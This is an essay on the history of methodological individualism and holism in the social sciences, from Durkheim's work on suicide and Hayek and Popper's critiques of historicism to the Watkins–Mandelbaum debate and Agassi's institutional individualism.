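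The evidence for concealment is indirect. Catholics' death rate from all causes was 16% higher than Protestants', so some of the extra sudden deaths may have been recorded correctly. Concealment would count against Durkheim's explanation of the suicide rate, but it would not justify doubting sociological theories in general. If families and doctors falsified death certificates because they feared the judgment of priests and neighbours, that is a good example of what Durkheim meant by constraint, and of how groups influence what people do.

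A later study found a difference in suicide rates between religious groups that misrecording probably doesn't explain. Spoerri, Zwahlen and colleagues (2010), in *Religion and assisted and non-assisted suicide in Switzerland*, linked the 2000 census to death records for 3.7 million people aged 35 to 94. Over the next five years, the annual suicide rate per 100,000 was 19.7 among Catholics, 28.5 among Protestants and 39.0 among people with no religious affiliation. Catholics did not have more deaths than Protestants in the categories that might include misrecorded suicides. Age, education, marital status and the other social differences the study measured did not explain the gap.

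This doesn't show that the 1897 figures were right or that integration is the cause. The gap was especially wide among older people for deaths by poisoning, most of which were assisted suicides. Catholic doctrine is an obvious alternative to community ties as an explanation for that gap. In *Knocking on Heaven's Door*, Becker and Woessmann (2011) also consider, alongside integration, the Catholic practice of confession and differences in belief about God's grace.

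The most relevant evidence for Durkheim's rule is in *Denomination, Religious Context, and Suicide*, in which Van Tubergen, te Grotenhuis and Ultee used Dutch data on individuals from 1936 to 1973. They found that where a larger share of a municipality's population was religious, suicide was less likely among members of every denomination and also among people who belonged to no church. Personal faith can't explain why unbelievers were less likely to kill themselves in more religious towns, so the explanation has to include something about the town.

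That counts in Durkheim's favour, but individualists can accommodate it. The study considers two reasons for the effect, that religious networks give support and that religious communities prohibit suicide. Both work through what neighbours do and think. The finding rules out explaining each person's risk by that person's characteristics alone.

### From causes to functions

Durkheim influenced later holists partly through his account of functions. He insisted that showing what an institution is useful for does not explain how it arose. For example, French law kept the Roman rule that a wife's husband is the father of her children. The rule had once protected the father's property rights over the children, but by Durkheim's time it mostly protected the children's rights. Since the rule existed before it served this later purpose, that purpose could hardly explain how it arose.

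Durkheim nevertheless thought that a complete explanation of an institution must usually include its function, because an institution that takes effort and achieves nothing is unlikely to last. His best example is punishment. People punish crimes because crimes offend strong shared feelings, and punishment keeps those feelings strong, so it helps to preserve its own cause.

The British anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown built on this idea, explaining customs and rituals by what they contribute to the continuity of a social structure. Bronisław Malinowski, the other leading functionalist in anthropology, gave more weight to individuals' needs. In the United States, Talcott Parsons tried in *The Structure of Social Action* (1937) to combine Durkheim's ideas with Weber's. By the 1950s he was analysing societies as systems with four needs: adapting to their surroundings, attaining goals, integrating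 their parts and maintaining their values.

Explanations of this kind account for an institution's persistence by its effects, as when someone says the state survives because it serves the ruling class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people used to associate methodological holism with such explanations but no longer do. The explanations are suspect partly because their proponents often don't say how the effect keeps the institution going, an objection Jon Elster later pressed. Durkheim at least sketched how this works in the case of punishment.

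### Was Durkheim an individualist in practice?

The French sociologist Raymond Boudon thought Durkheim's explanations were individualist, and better than his rule. Boudon's favourite example was Durkheim's treatment of magic in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912). People who perform a rain ritual tend to do so around the season when rain is due, so rain often follows. When it doesn't, they blame a mistake in the ritual, much as a scientist with a good theory first suspects the equipment. On this reading, Durkheim explains a collective belief by the reasons individuals have for holding it, given what they know, which is a kind of explanation Weber could have accepted.

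One can read parts of *Suicide* the same way. In a boom, people come to expect more than they can get, and we can understand their disappointment. Durkheim didn't collect evidence about what individuals expected, but his explanation depends on their having had expectations.

Bulle goes further in *Methodological Individualism as Holism of the Parts*, stating that Durkheim was, in his own time, a methodological individualist. She distinguishes "causal holism", in which a whole acts on its parts as a separate force, from a "holism of the parts", in which only the parts act but have some of their properties because they belong to the whole. She regards methodological individualism as a holism of the parts. Her reading is supported by a note in the second edition of the *Rules*, in which Durkheim wrote that individuals are "the only active elements" in society.

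Other passages are much harder to fit, such as those where Durkheim described individual natures as "indeterminate matter" that society shapes, and a group as a mental individual of a new kind. These might be careless metaphors, but they are the basis for his rule of explaining social facts by social facts.

Boudon's examples show that Durkheim broke his own ban on psychological explanation, and that his work is often better for it, but not that he was a methodological individualist. Durkheim treated the weak ties of a religious community as the cause of its high suicide rate, not as a provisional explanation until someone had studied the motives of those who killed themselves. He regarded questions about intention as too subjective for science. That makes him, in practice, something like a moderate holist. Bulle can still call him an individualist in her wider sense, but that sense would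 also cover most holists who deny that societies act as separate forces, so the name would tell us little about where Durkheim and Weber disagreed.

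## Hayek and Popper argue against social wholes and laws of history (1942–1957)

Weber objected to collective concepts because they hid the motives he wanted to understand. Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper, who had both left Vienna in the 1930s, also thought such concepts politically dangerous. Hayek's main contribution was the essay "Scientism and the Study of Society", published in *Economica* between 1942 and 1944 and reprinted in *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952). Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* followed in the same journal in 1944 and 1945 and became a book in 1957. His larger work, *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, appeared in 1945. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a central aim of both Popper works was to explain the origin and nature of totalitarianism.

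### Ideas that guide action and ideas about society

Hayek used "scientism" to mean slavish imitation of the method and language of the natural sciences in fields where they don't fit. Physical scientists make progress by replacing our everyday classification of things. Ice and water look different, for example, but a chemist treats them as the same substance. Social scientists can't discard everyday classifications, because people act on them. An ordinary hammer and a steam hammer have nothing in common except what people think they are for. Similarly, in social science a medicine is whatever people believe will cure them, and learning that it doesn't work won't help explain why they buy it.

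The data of social science are therefore ideas. But people also have theories about society, which are not data in the same sense. If people come to believe that rye bread is healthy and its price rises, their belief is a cause of the rise. If they also believe that speculators pushed the price up, that is a theory about the rise, and it may be false. Hayek regarded "the economic system", "capitalism" and "imperialism" as popular theories of this kind. By methodological individualism he meant starting from the ideas that guide individuals' actions and refusing to treat such theories as facts. Someone who tries to observe capitalism as he would a stone or an animal has adopted a vague theory while believing that he is being objective.

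Hayek thought social science should start from people's attitudes, taking them as given, and leave the explanation of conscious action to psychologists. He wasn't an atomist. He thought the elements of social structure were people's attitudes towards one another, not whole persons. When one policeman replaces another, for example, the new man may differ from the old in almost every way, but he takes over the same attitudes towards other people, and they take the same attitudes towards him.

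His distinction is harder to draw in other cases. Depositors who believe that "the banking system" is about to collapse have a theory about a whole, and they withdraw their money because of it. Hayek allowed that social scientists might have to draw the line differently in different contexts, and he could say that the depositors' theory counts as data whether or not it is true. But the data then include collective terms, as they did when Weber described officials who believe in the state.

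Hayek also wrote that social wholes exist to the extent that our theory of how their parts are connected is correct. So if economists' theory of the price system is correct, the price system exists. We need a theory to recognise it, but on Hayek's own account physicists also need theories to know about electrons. He objects to people who take a whole for granted before anyone has worked out how its parts are connected. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out explanations that refer to a well-understood whole.

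### The path and the planner

Hayek's simplest example of working out such connections is how footpaths form in wild, broken country. At first, each walker looks for what seems to him the best way across. Once somebody has used a route, it is a little easier to follow, so later walkers are more likely to choose it, which makes it easier still. Eventually the walkers' deliberate choices produce a few clear tracks that nobody designed, and people stop using the other routes.

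Hayek thought we find this theory convincing because we know how we would behave in the walkers' place, not because we have watched paths form. The theory applies to hundreds of paths but doesn't tell us where a particular one will run. He called this an explanation of the principle, which rules out some results without predicting a specific one. He said economists' equations for the prices of all goods also explain only the principle, because nobody knows the values of all the constants in them. *Reason, scientism, and methodology* traces his later concept of complexity to this essay and others from the same project.

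The path forms much as money does in Menger's account, but we can follow every step. The example also shows that an undesigned order need not be a good one. If the first walker went round a fallen tree, later walkers may keep to his detour long after the tree has rotted, even though a surveyor could lay out a better path, because untrodden ground is still harder to cross.

Hayek's case against central planning therefore also needs a claim about knowledge. He thought that central planners wanted to treat the whole of society as an engineer treats a machine. The engineer has one goal and known quantities of materials, and he can complete the design in his head before anyone starts work. But much useful knowledge is about passing circumstances, such as where someone can get a particular machine most quickly this week. Merchants make their living from such knowledge, and no single person ever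 has all of it. Prices allow people to benefit from it without collecting it in one place. The path works in a similar way, because each walker's choice reflects what he could see of the ground, and people who follow the track benefit from what he saw without having seen it themselves.

The conclusion depends on whether planners could gather or replace this knowledge, and methodological individualism doesn't settle that. In the 1930s the socialist economist Oskar Lange accepted the standard theory of prices, which starts from individual choices, and argued that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. Hayek couldn't refute him by pointing out that only individuals act. He had a better reply to people who say that society is more than its individual members and then demand that it be consciously controlled. Conscious control, he argued, would subject society to some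 individual's mind.

### Popper's two senses of "whole"

Popper distinguished two meanings of "whole" in the claim that social scientists should study society as a whole. The word can mean all the properties of a thing, including all the relations between its parts, or only the properties that make the thing an organised structure instead of a heap. A melody is a whole in the second sense, because we recognise it in a different key even though all the notes have changed. Popper had no objection to studying structures, but he thought it trivial to say that a whole is more than the sum of its parts, since even three apples on a plate stand in some relation to one another.

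But nobody can study a whole in the sense of a totality, because every description leaves something out. Hayek made the same point with the example of weeds in his garden. To explain their pattern, he would need to know about differences in soil, sunlight and moisture, but not everything about the plot.

Popper accused holists of using the legitimate sense of "whole", meaning a structure, to defend ambitions that involve the totality, especially remodelling an entire society. He thought complete control was logically impossible, because each new control creates new social relations that someone would also have to control.

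This is a good argument against anyone who wants to study or control everything at once, but most holist explanations are narrower than that. Someone who blames a bank's failure on its low reserve has picked out one feature of the bank, just as Durkheim picked out the weak ties of a religious community. Popper's distinction leaves open whether structural features like these can explain anything without further explanation in terms of individuals.

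### Trends, laws and future knowledge

Popper used "historicism" for the view that social scientists should aim mainly to predict history, and can do so by discovering its rhythms, patterns, laws or trends. His chief examples of historicists were Plato and Marx. Other writers use the word for quite different views.

Popper argued that historicists confuse trends with laws. A law concerns what happens whenever certain conditions hold, whereas a trend is what has been happening in a particular place over a particular period. A population may grow for a thousand years and then start to shrink within a decade. Explaining its growth requires both laws and the conditions that kept it going, and it will continue only as long as those conditions last. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Popper accused Mill and other historicists of believing in "absolute trends", which don't depend on any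 conditions. Human history has also happened only once, so nobody can test a supposed law of its development on other cases. Popper remarked that carefully watching a single caterpillar wouldn't let us predict that it would turn into a butterfly.

A historicist who replies that the conditions behind a trend will last has to say what those conditions are and why they will last, which is much harder than showing that the trend exists.

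By 1957 Popper thought he had shown historicism to be a poor method but had not refuted it, so he offered a refutation in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

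Popper's argument works for anything that depends on the content of future discoveries. Nobody in 1850, for example, could have forecast the effects of nuclear weapons on diplomacy. But some future events depend much less on new knowledge. If births in a town have fallen by half, its schools will probably have fewer pupils in six years. Popper accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, so he concluded only that nobody can have a general theory of where history is going.

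The refutation of historicism is no argument for methodological individualism, because it doesn't concern social wholes. It applies even to an individualist who hopes to derive the course of history from human nature, and Popper regarded Mill as a historicist of roughly this kind. It doesn't affect a holist who explains a past bank failure by low reserves and makes no forecast.

### Popper against psychologism

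In *The Open Society*, Popper rejected Mill's psychologism and preferred Marx's view that people's social existence determines their consciousness.

One of his reasons was that many social phenomena are unintended. A man who wants to buy a house doesn't want house prices to rise, but by entering the market as a buyer he tends to raise them. The buyer's motives alone don't explain this. We also have to know about the market, including how many houses are for sale and how many other people are looking.

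Popper's other reason was that nobody ever lived before society. Believers in psychologism who explain a custom by people's motives must admit that earlier customs helped form those motives. If they explain the earlier customs by still earlier motives, they eventually arrive at human beings who had a psychology but no society. Popper called this a myth, since our ancestors were probably social before they were human. The argument also counts against Menger's claim about the origins of social phenomena.

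Popper nevertheless insisted on methodological individualism. He wanted social scientists to explain an action mainly by the person's situation, an approach he called situational logic. But if the situation always includes institutions, and we can't trace these back to a time when there were only individuals, it is hard to say what his rule excludes. It seems to allow an explanation that cites the housing market, and it isn't clear why it should exclude one that cites a bank's reserves.

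### Knowing people from the inside

Hayek and Popper recommended much the same method for different reasons. Hayek agreed with Menger and Weber that social scientists know individuals from the inside, in a way that physicists can't know atoms. Social scientists can therefore start from individuals, whereas physicists have to start from complex phenomena and infer the elements. Hayek also thought that social scientists know about social wholes only through theories, which gave him a further reason to begin with individuals.

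Popper held that all theoretical sciences use the same method, in which scientists propose hypotheses and try to refute them. He quoted Hayek's remark that social theories mostly rule out certain results, and replied that natural laws do this too. He accepted that we may get ideas about other people by looking into ourselves, but he held that what matters to science is how someone tested a theory, and that how they arrived at it is a private matter.

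Popper was probably right that explanations should be tested, as Weber had already asked. But this position leaves Popper with less reason to be a methodological individualist. If claims about a depositor's motives and a bank's fragility are both hypotheses, and the one about the bank survives severe tests, his account of science gives him no reason to reject it as a final explanation. He pointed out that "the army" is an abstract concept, while the men and women in uniform are concrete, but he didn't think physicists should give up their abstract concepts. His student Watkins later tried to give methodological individualism a better defence.

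Hayek's reason also has difficulties. Lourenço, in *Hayek's "Scientism" essay*, finds problems in Hayek's arguments for separating the natural sciences from ordinary experience and offers a different justification. Even if we understand individuals from the inside, this shows only that they are a good place to start, not that everything else we can learn about society is less reliable.

Hayek's account of minds also raises a problem for his view of groups. He dismissed theories of a collective mind as a source of pseudo-problems. Yet he held that to speak of a mind is to say that we can successfully interpret certain phenomena by analogy with our own minds. A firm that pursues the same goal for years, corrects its mistakes and honours its contracts might pass this test. Hayek could reply that we understand the firm better by studying how its members' minds interact. Even if we do, the simpler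 interpretation of the firm as a mind could still be successful.

### Who held these views?

Some critics thought Popper had invented the position he attacked. *Historical Laws*, a review of *The Poverty of Historicism*, objects that he built historicism out of "disparate elements of disparate theories". The reviewer says Popper's definition included practically every theory that takes history seriously, but was still selective enough to connect historicism with totalitarianism. Mises Wire mentions but sets aside another reply, that Marx described tendencies and did not make unconditional predictions.

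But some people did hold roughly the views that Hayek and Popper attacked. Hayek quotes Comte's claim that in the study of society we know the whole much better than its parts. The Marxist writer Novack, in *Understanding History*, argued against Popper that human affairs are lawful and that social scientists should try to predict them. The objection is fairer on behalf of Durkheim and later holists. They could reject laws of history and total planning and still explain social facts by other social facts, and Hayek and Popper gave them little reason to give up such explanations.

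The political argument is weaker still. Hayek admitted that methodological and political collectivism are logically distinct, but thought the first led to the second, because central planning loses its intellectual basis if nobody can grasp society as a whole. Even if he was right, this gives us a reason to worry about how people will use holist explanations, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are false.

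### Hayek's later turn to evolution

Hayek was still attacking scientism in his 1974 Nobel lecture, where he repeated his wartime definition of it and blamed it for the belief that governments can permanently assure full employment by maintaining total spending. But his own explanations had changed. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he explained customs such as private property and honest dealing by their effects on the groups that practised them. These groups grew richer and larger than others, so their customs spread, although the members didn't understand why the customs were useful. He extended the idea to religions, arguing that those that survived had supported property and the family.

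This is quite unlike the example of the path, where a walker follows a track because he can see that it is easier. Someone who respects property because he thinks God commands it has a reason that may be unrelated to why the custom survived. Hayek explains its survival by what it did for the group, much as Durkheim explained punishment, but he adds competition between groups. An explanatory individualist could still accept this explanation, because groups grow only when people have children, move in or copy their neighbours. But it no longer starts from the ideas that guide people's actions, and starting there was what Hayek had meant by methodological individualism in the 1940s.

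## Watkins and Mandelbaum dispute rock-bottom explanation and societal facts (1952–1959)

Popper recommended methodological individualism, but his own account of science gave it little support. Watkins tried to defend it better in a series of papers between 1952 and 1959. His main critics were the American philosophers Maurice Mandelbaum and Leon Goldstein, and Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist in London.

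### An argument from ration books

In "Ideal Types and Historical Explanation" (1952), Watkins stated the individualist rule that social scientists should deduce social events from principles about how the people involved behave, together with descriptions of their situations. He called the opposite rule methodological holism, which is to deduce what individuals do from laws about the whole social system, together with descriptions of their places in it. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the contrast to this article and calls the contrast "usually tendentious". Few of Watkins's critics held holism as he defined it.

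Watkins defended the individualist rule by arguing that social things are human creations. A mountain would exist even if nobody had ever seen it, but a ration book, which Britons still used to buy food in 1952, depends on what officials, shopkeepers and shoppers think of it. Without their attitudes it would be a few pieces of cardboard. Watkins said the same of laws, prices and prime ministers. He argued that if individuals' attitudes form social things, any explanation of how those things came about must be individualist.

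Watkins was right to withdraw this inference later that year. A shopkeeper's attitude helps make a piece of cardboard a ration book, but it doesn't explain why there is rationing. The shopkeeper has the attitude because the government rations food, which it does because the country is short of food and foreign currency. An individualist may be able to trace these causes back to the actions of more individuals, but the premise doesn't guarantee it. The premise does support the weaker claim that anyone who explains how rationing ended should expect to find people who changed what they thought or did.

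### Half-way and rock-bottom explanations

In *Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences*, Watkins (1957) treated methodological individualism as a regulative principle, a rule about what the premises of explanations in a particular field may contain. He admitted that this part of methodology was "metaphysically impregnated".

Watkins took as his model the principle of mechanism in physics, which holds that the physical world ultimately consists of particles that obey simple mechanical laws. Physicists can explain the pressure of a gas by its volume and temperature, but he considered this an unfinished or *half-way* explanation. They reach a *rock-bottom* explanation when they deduce the pressure from the properties and relations of the particles.

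He drew the same distinction for inflation, in a passage quoted in Steven Lukes's *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*. An economist who explains inflation by full employment has given only a half-way explanation. A rock-bottom explanation has to deduce the inflation from individuals' dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations with one another. It might start from the fact that workers ask for higher pay when they can easily find another job. Employers agree because they can't easily replace them, and shops raise their prices because customers have more to spend.

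A rock-bottom explanation can refer to anonymous individuals, and the economist need only describe typical ones. Watkins used this point to answer Gellner, who had said that individualism would turn social scientists into "biographers *en grande série*", or mass producers of biographies. A rock-bottom explanation can also leave some things unexplained. Miller (1978), in *Methodological Individualism and Social Explanation*, adapts an example in which a tribe's marriage customs explain a pattern in its population. An individualist has to explain the customs, perhaps by what people in the tribe believe about incest, but doesn't have to explain why they believe it.

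Watkins also did not require anyone to carry out the deduction. A physicist can reasonably claim that the movements of individual molecules explain the damage from a bomb, even though nobody could trace them all, because physicists have derived many simpler results from the behaviour of molecules. But economists in 1957 had derived much less about inflation from the behaviour of individuals.

The economist A. W. Phillips showed Watkins how difficult such deductions can be. Watkins had written as if an economist could show that an economic system with negative feedback, in which people's reactions to a change push against it, will be stable. In a note he called this "unduly complacent". Suppose corn costs 10 pence more than usual, so farmers plant more, and the next harvest brings the price to 5 pence below usual. If each swing is half the size of the last, the price soon settles. If the price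 instead goes from 10 pence above usual to 12 pence below, and the swings keep growing in that proportion, it never settles. The farmers have the same reasons in both cases. An economist needs numbers to know which to expect, and Watkins conceded that economic measurements seldom provide them.

The comparison with physics has another drawback for Watkins. He contrasted mechanism with the "organicist idea of physical fields", just as he contrasted individualism with holism, but physicists came to accept fields and stopped believing that everything physical consists of particles obeying mechanical laws. Mechanism had still been a very fruitful principle. If methodological individualism resembles it, we have a good reason to look for explanations in terms of individuals, but no reason to be sure in advance that we will always find them.

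### What Watkins exempted and what he ruled out

Watkins allowed two exceptions. One is statistical regularities that arise from accidents. Suppose a thousand people start, one after another, from the middle of a symmetrical room with an exit on each side, and about five hundred leave by each. Watkins wouldn't explain this by people's slight leanings towards one exit, because he would then have to explain why the leanings were evenly divided. The other is behaviour that spreads through some physical connection between people's nervous systems, as he thought happened in panicking crowds. He believed such behaviour could never sustain a long-lived institution like a bank, a legal system or a church.

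The statistical exception may cover more than he intended. Durkheim was impressed by how little a country's suicide rate changes from year to year. We should expect some of this steadiness whenever millions of people each have a small and roughly independent chance of doing something, whatever their reasons. This doesn't explain why the chance is higher in one country than in another. Historians can't always ignore panic either, because it can help destroy a bank in a morning, even though it can't sustain one for generations.

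Watkins thought that only people move history, so he rejected the idea of a long economic cycle that drives itself while people conform to it. He also claimed that the people concerned could alter any social tendency if they wanted to and had the right information.

That last claim is too strong even for an individualist. Suppose every crew in a fishing port wants the stock of fish to recover and knows that overfishing is causing its decline. A crew that stays in harbour loses its income and does almost nothing for the stock unless the others stay too. Unless the crews can bind one another to stop, they all keep fishing. This explanation is entirely about individuals, yet the decline continues even though they all want it to end.

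### Mandelbaum's bank teller

Watkins wrote that if holism means that "superhuman agents or factors" are at work in history, then individualism and holism are the only alternatives. Mandelbaum had already described a third position in "Societal Facts" (1955). He used "societal fact" to mean any fact about how a society is organised, and argued that nobody can fully translate every statement about such facts into statements about what individuals think and do.

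Mandelbaum's example was a bank withdrawal. A man fills out a slip and hands it to the teller, who gives him notes and coins. A companion has to explain this to a visitor from the Trobriand Islands who knows nothing about banks. The companion can say that the man filled out the slip to get the notes, and that he wanted the notes because shop assistants would give him goods for them. This explanation mentions only individuals and how they behave towards one another. But the visitor might then fill out a slip and hand it to a stranger in the street. To teach him that the slip works only with a teller, and only for someone who has deposited money, the companion has to explain at least the rudiments of banking.

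We can see the difficulty by trying to define "teller" without mentioning banks. We can't define a teller as someone who hands over notes in return for signed slips, because a friend might do that as a favour, and a teller is still a teller at lunch. We have to add that a bank employs her to do it. A bank, roughly, is an organisation that accepts legal tender from people and contracts to repay it. Legal tender is money that the law obliges creditors to accept, and a contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Each of these definitions introduces more social terms. Defining a bank as whatever people believe to be a bank doesn't help, because the description of their belief still uses the word "bank".

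This leaves the individualist to find a definition, though it doesn't prove that none is possible. Mandelbaum agreed that we learn about institutions, and test statements about them, by watching people. But the evidence for a statement is different from its meaning. Lukes makes a similar point about armies. Statements about an army are true only because certain statements about individuals are true, but the two kinds of statement don't mean the same thing.

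Mandelbaum also denied that his argument made societies independent of people. Without people there would be no banks, even if the word "bank" is hard to define. Watkins's choice between individuals and superhuman agents therefore leaves out a coherent position.

Watkins thought that much of the opposition to individualism came from noticing that people run into social obstacles. Mandelbaum had concluded that societal facts constrain individuals from outside, and Watkins accepted this in a note to his 1957 article. He wrote that, apart from physical things, the environment that frustrates someone consists of other people and "their habits, inertia, loyalties, rivalries and so on". He denied only that irreducible laws of society or history ever frustrate people or carry them along.

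This deals well with constraint but doesn't answer the argument about translation. Watkins didn't need to answer it, because his principle is about explanations, not definitions. As Miller points out, probably nobody can define "marriage" in individualist terms, but people's beliefs about marriage may still explain a marriage custom, which is all the principle requires.

The teller example does count against a stricter individualist, who would keep social terms out of explanations altogether. In Lukes's version, a Martian sees a man mark a piece of paper that another has handed him through iron bars. Once the Martian learns that the man is a bank teller certifying a withdrawal slip, he can explain what he saw. If the individualist allows this explanation because a teller is a person, he also allows a fact about banks into it. Lukes later used this concession against methodological individualism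 as a whole.

### Irreducible laws without inevitability

Individualists could still worry that anyone who believes in irreducible social laws must believe that history is inevitable. Mandelbaum answered this in "Societal Laws" (1957) by classifying laws in two ways. A *functional* law relates a change in one factor to a change in another. A *directional* law describes a sequence of changes over time. A law of either kind is *global* if it is about a society as a whole, and *abstractive* if it is about particular features of a society. This table illustrates the four combinations with examples, some of which are probably false.

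| | Abstractive | Global |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | In a slump, banks with smaller reserves fail more often | When one part of a society changes, the others adjust to keep the whole stable |
| Directional | In every country, banking becomes concentrated in fewer and fewer firms | Every society passes from feudalism to capitalism and then to socialism |

A directional global law would give history a fixed course, but the functional abstractive laws Mandelbaum wanted to defend would not. We can't tell from the law about reserves whether there will be a slump or how much cash any bank will hold. To predict anything from it, we need to know those conditions, and people can change them. If managers keep more cash, fewer banks fail, and the law is still true. Popper allowed social scientists to predict what will happen under stated conditions, so he had no reason to reject a law for having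 this form.

Mandelbaum thus showed that somebody can believe in irreducible social laws without believing in historical inevitability. Whether any such laws exist is less clear. An individualist can explain the law about reserves by what depositors do in a slump, and this explanation would be no worse if nobody could translate "reserve" into individualist terms. Later holists argued against reduction on different grounds, namely that many arrangements of individuals can produce the same social property.

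### Where dispositions come from

Watkins's rock-bottom explanations start from what individuals believe and are disposed to do. In *Symposium* (Gellner and Lucas 1956), a debate about explanation in history, Gellner objected that dispositions are often what historians need to explain. A depositor's willingness to trust banks, for example, may result from growing up in a country where the state has insured deposits for fifty years. Gellner thought that dispositions also depend logically on society, because we can't describe many of them without mentioning their social setting, just as nobody can be disposed to vote for the opposition where there are no elections. He accepted that history is about people, but denied that its explanations must always be in terms of people.

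Goldstein made a related criticism in 1956. He argued that social scientists need theories of how a culture forms the people who grow up in it, and that Watkins's principle ruled out such theories. Watkins replied that individualists can explain how people acquire their dispositions, provided the explanation is individualist too. It might describe how a child responds, consciously or not, to a series of situations that parents and teachers create.

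So the principle doesn't forbid such research. But the parents and teachers also acquired their dispositions in a society, and so did the people who brought them up. Popper had argued against psychologism that we never get back to human beings who lived before there was any society. By the same reasoning, we never get back to institutions that existed before there were people. We find both at every stage of the causal history. Watkins therefore needed some further reason for calling an explanation rock-bottom if it stops at individuals and half-way if it stops at an institution.

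Goldstein suspected that the reason was ontological. In 1958 he distinguished two theses in Watkins's work, one about what exists in society and one about how to explain it, and charged that Watkins relied on the first while claiming to defend only a method. Watkins's statement of the principle does begin by claiming that individual people are "the ultimate constituents of the social world", but as Lukes notes, this is hardly more than the truism that society consists of people. It is also unfair to say that Watkins hid his ontology, because he had announced that his subject was full of metaphysics, and he went on answering Goldstein in print until 1959. More importantly, Goldstein was right that someone can accept the claim about constituents and still reject the rule about explanation, as Watkins had admitted in 1952.

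Watkins's use of the word "disposition" is also unclear. Miller observes that if it covers any tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, Watkins's principle excludes almost nothing. It would allow a Marxist to explain capitalists' opposition to strikes by saying that members of a ruling class are disposed to believe whatever justifies their interests. Watkins meant to exclude such explanations, so Miller takes Watkins, like Weber, to mean the reasons people have for what they do.

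On that reading the principle excludes too much. In Miller's example, John is out of work and asks his grocer for credit, saying that he is sure to get a job within a month. John has plenty of evidence that he won't and is clever enough to understand it, but he is honest and shows no sign of lying. The grocer may reasonably conclude that John believes what he says because he needs credit and needs to go on thinking of himself as honest. Those needs explain his belief, but they aren't *his* reason for holding it. If a whole class can deceive itself in this way, social scientists should be free to find out whether it has. The explanation is still about individuals and their needs, so the example counts against Watkins's principle as Miller interprets it, not against explanatory individualism in general.

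### Definition and reduction

In "Methodological Individualisms" (1958), the philosopher May Brodbeck separated two questions that both sides had tended to treat as one: whether we can define social terms by referring to individuals, and whether we can deduce laws about groups from laws about individuals. She thought we can define social terms this way, which Mandelbaum denied. But she thought the question about laws was factual, and that nobody could settle it by reflecting on what groups are. Suppose we know how people behave alone and in pairs. To deduce how they behave in a crowd of ten thousand, we also need to know how their behaviour changes as a group gets larger, and there may be no general law about that.

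Even a successful deduction wouldn't show that economists must always give rock-bottom explanations. If a driver asks why his tyre has become harder, "the air inside has warmed up" is a good answer. A physicist can add an account of how the molecules produce the extra pressure, but the first answer was already correct. Watkins called half-way explanations unfinished rather than false, and his comparison with physics doesn't show that stopping there is a mistake. An economist who explains inflation by full employment has a better reason to go further if the relation might break down, for instance because workers come to expect inflation and ask for higher wages in advance.

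## Institutional individualism and the logic of the situation (1960–1975)

Joseph Agassi, another of Popper's students, gave up Watkins's distinction between rock-bottom and half-way explanations. In "Methodological Individualism" (1960), he argued that social scientists may use institutions to explain what people do, provided they don't credit institutions with aims. He called this position institutional individualism, attributed it to Popper, and restated it in 1975.

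### Institutions without aims

Agassi thought that institutions can exist without having aims or interests of their own. A traffic law, for example, affects how people drive but has no aims. He thought holists and traditional individualists both mistakenly assumed that if institutions exist, they must have aims. Holists accepted that institutions exist and concluded that they have aims. Individualists were sure that only people have aims, and concluded that institutions don't really exist, or at least that a satisfactory explanation must do without them.

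*Methodological Individualism and Institutional Individualism* (Agassi, Bulle and Di Iorio 2023) quotes Agassi's later statements of institutional individualism. He wrote that an institution has aims "only when people give it an aim", or when they act on what they take to be its interest, and that institutions exist, though "not in the same sense in which people exist". He described them as means of coordination that people accept by convention or agreement. This is compatible with ontological individualism, since an institution consists only of people and how they deal with one another.

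The economist Fernando Toboso, in *Institutional individualism and institutional change*, summarises the 1975 version in three rules:

- Only persons can pursue aims and promote interests, whether they act alone or in groups.
- The formal and informal rules that affect how people interact must be part of the explanation.
- Particular changes in institutions always result from the actions of some persons, and always take place within wider institutions.

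One of Toboso's examples, from the economist A. A. Schmid, concerns a plan for a national park on a peninsula in Lake Michigan. Most local people feared congestion and the loss of their cottage sites, and their congressman opposed the park. He later became a senator for the whole state and supported it. His largest group of voters was now the people of Detroit, who wanted somewhere to go outside the city. His wish to please voters can't alone explain why he changed his position, because he had it all along. The explanation must also include the expansion of his electorate to the whole state, but it doesn't have to attribute aims to the electoral boundary or to Michigan itself.

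### How a situational explanation works

Popper's own method, situational logic, shows how institutions can enter an explanation of what someone does. *Popperian Situational Analysis* describes his main example, a man called Richard who is crossing a road. Suppose he is on his way to catch a train. (The blog post *Problems with Popper's Rationality Principle* (2010) identifies him as Richard Gombrich, a scholar of Sanskrit.)

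A model of Richard's situation includes physical obstacles, such as moving cars, and institutions, such as traffic signals and the rules of the road. It also includes his aim and his knowledge, including what he thinks a red light means. It leaves out the Verdi he is humming and the Sanskrit texts he is thinking about, so that it applies to anyone in his position. Toboso gives the general form of such an explanation, following the philosopher Noretta Koertge. With the steps in a slightly different order, it looks like this for Richard:

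1. Richard's train leaves in ten minutes from the far side of a busy road. The light is against him, and he knows that the cars will stop when it changes.
2. In this situation, the appropriate thing to do is to wait for the light.
3. People act appropriately to their situation as they see it.
4. Therefore Richard waits.

Popper's *rationality principle* is the general claim that people act appropriately. He compared it to Newton's laws in a model of the solar system. A lamp and two wooden balls can show why the moon is sometimes in the earth's shadow, but we need laws of motion to explain why the earth and moon move as they do. Popper thought that a social model doesn't need laws of human psychology to play this part, as believers in psychologism supposed. The model already contains people's aims and knowledge, so we only have to assume that they act accordingly.

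The investigator has to describe the situation both as it was and as Richard saw it. If Richard steps in front of a car he hasn't noticed, his action may be appropriate to the road as he sees it, and the difference between the two descriptions explains the accident.

*Problems with Popper's Rationality Principle* objects that economists want to explain prices, booms and unemployment, which are unintended results of many people's actions, and that a model of one man crossing a road is at most a first step. If five hundred people leave a late train and hurry to the same crossing, they block one another. To explain this, we need to know how their actions combine, which the rationality principle doesn't specify.

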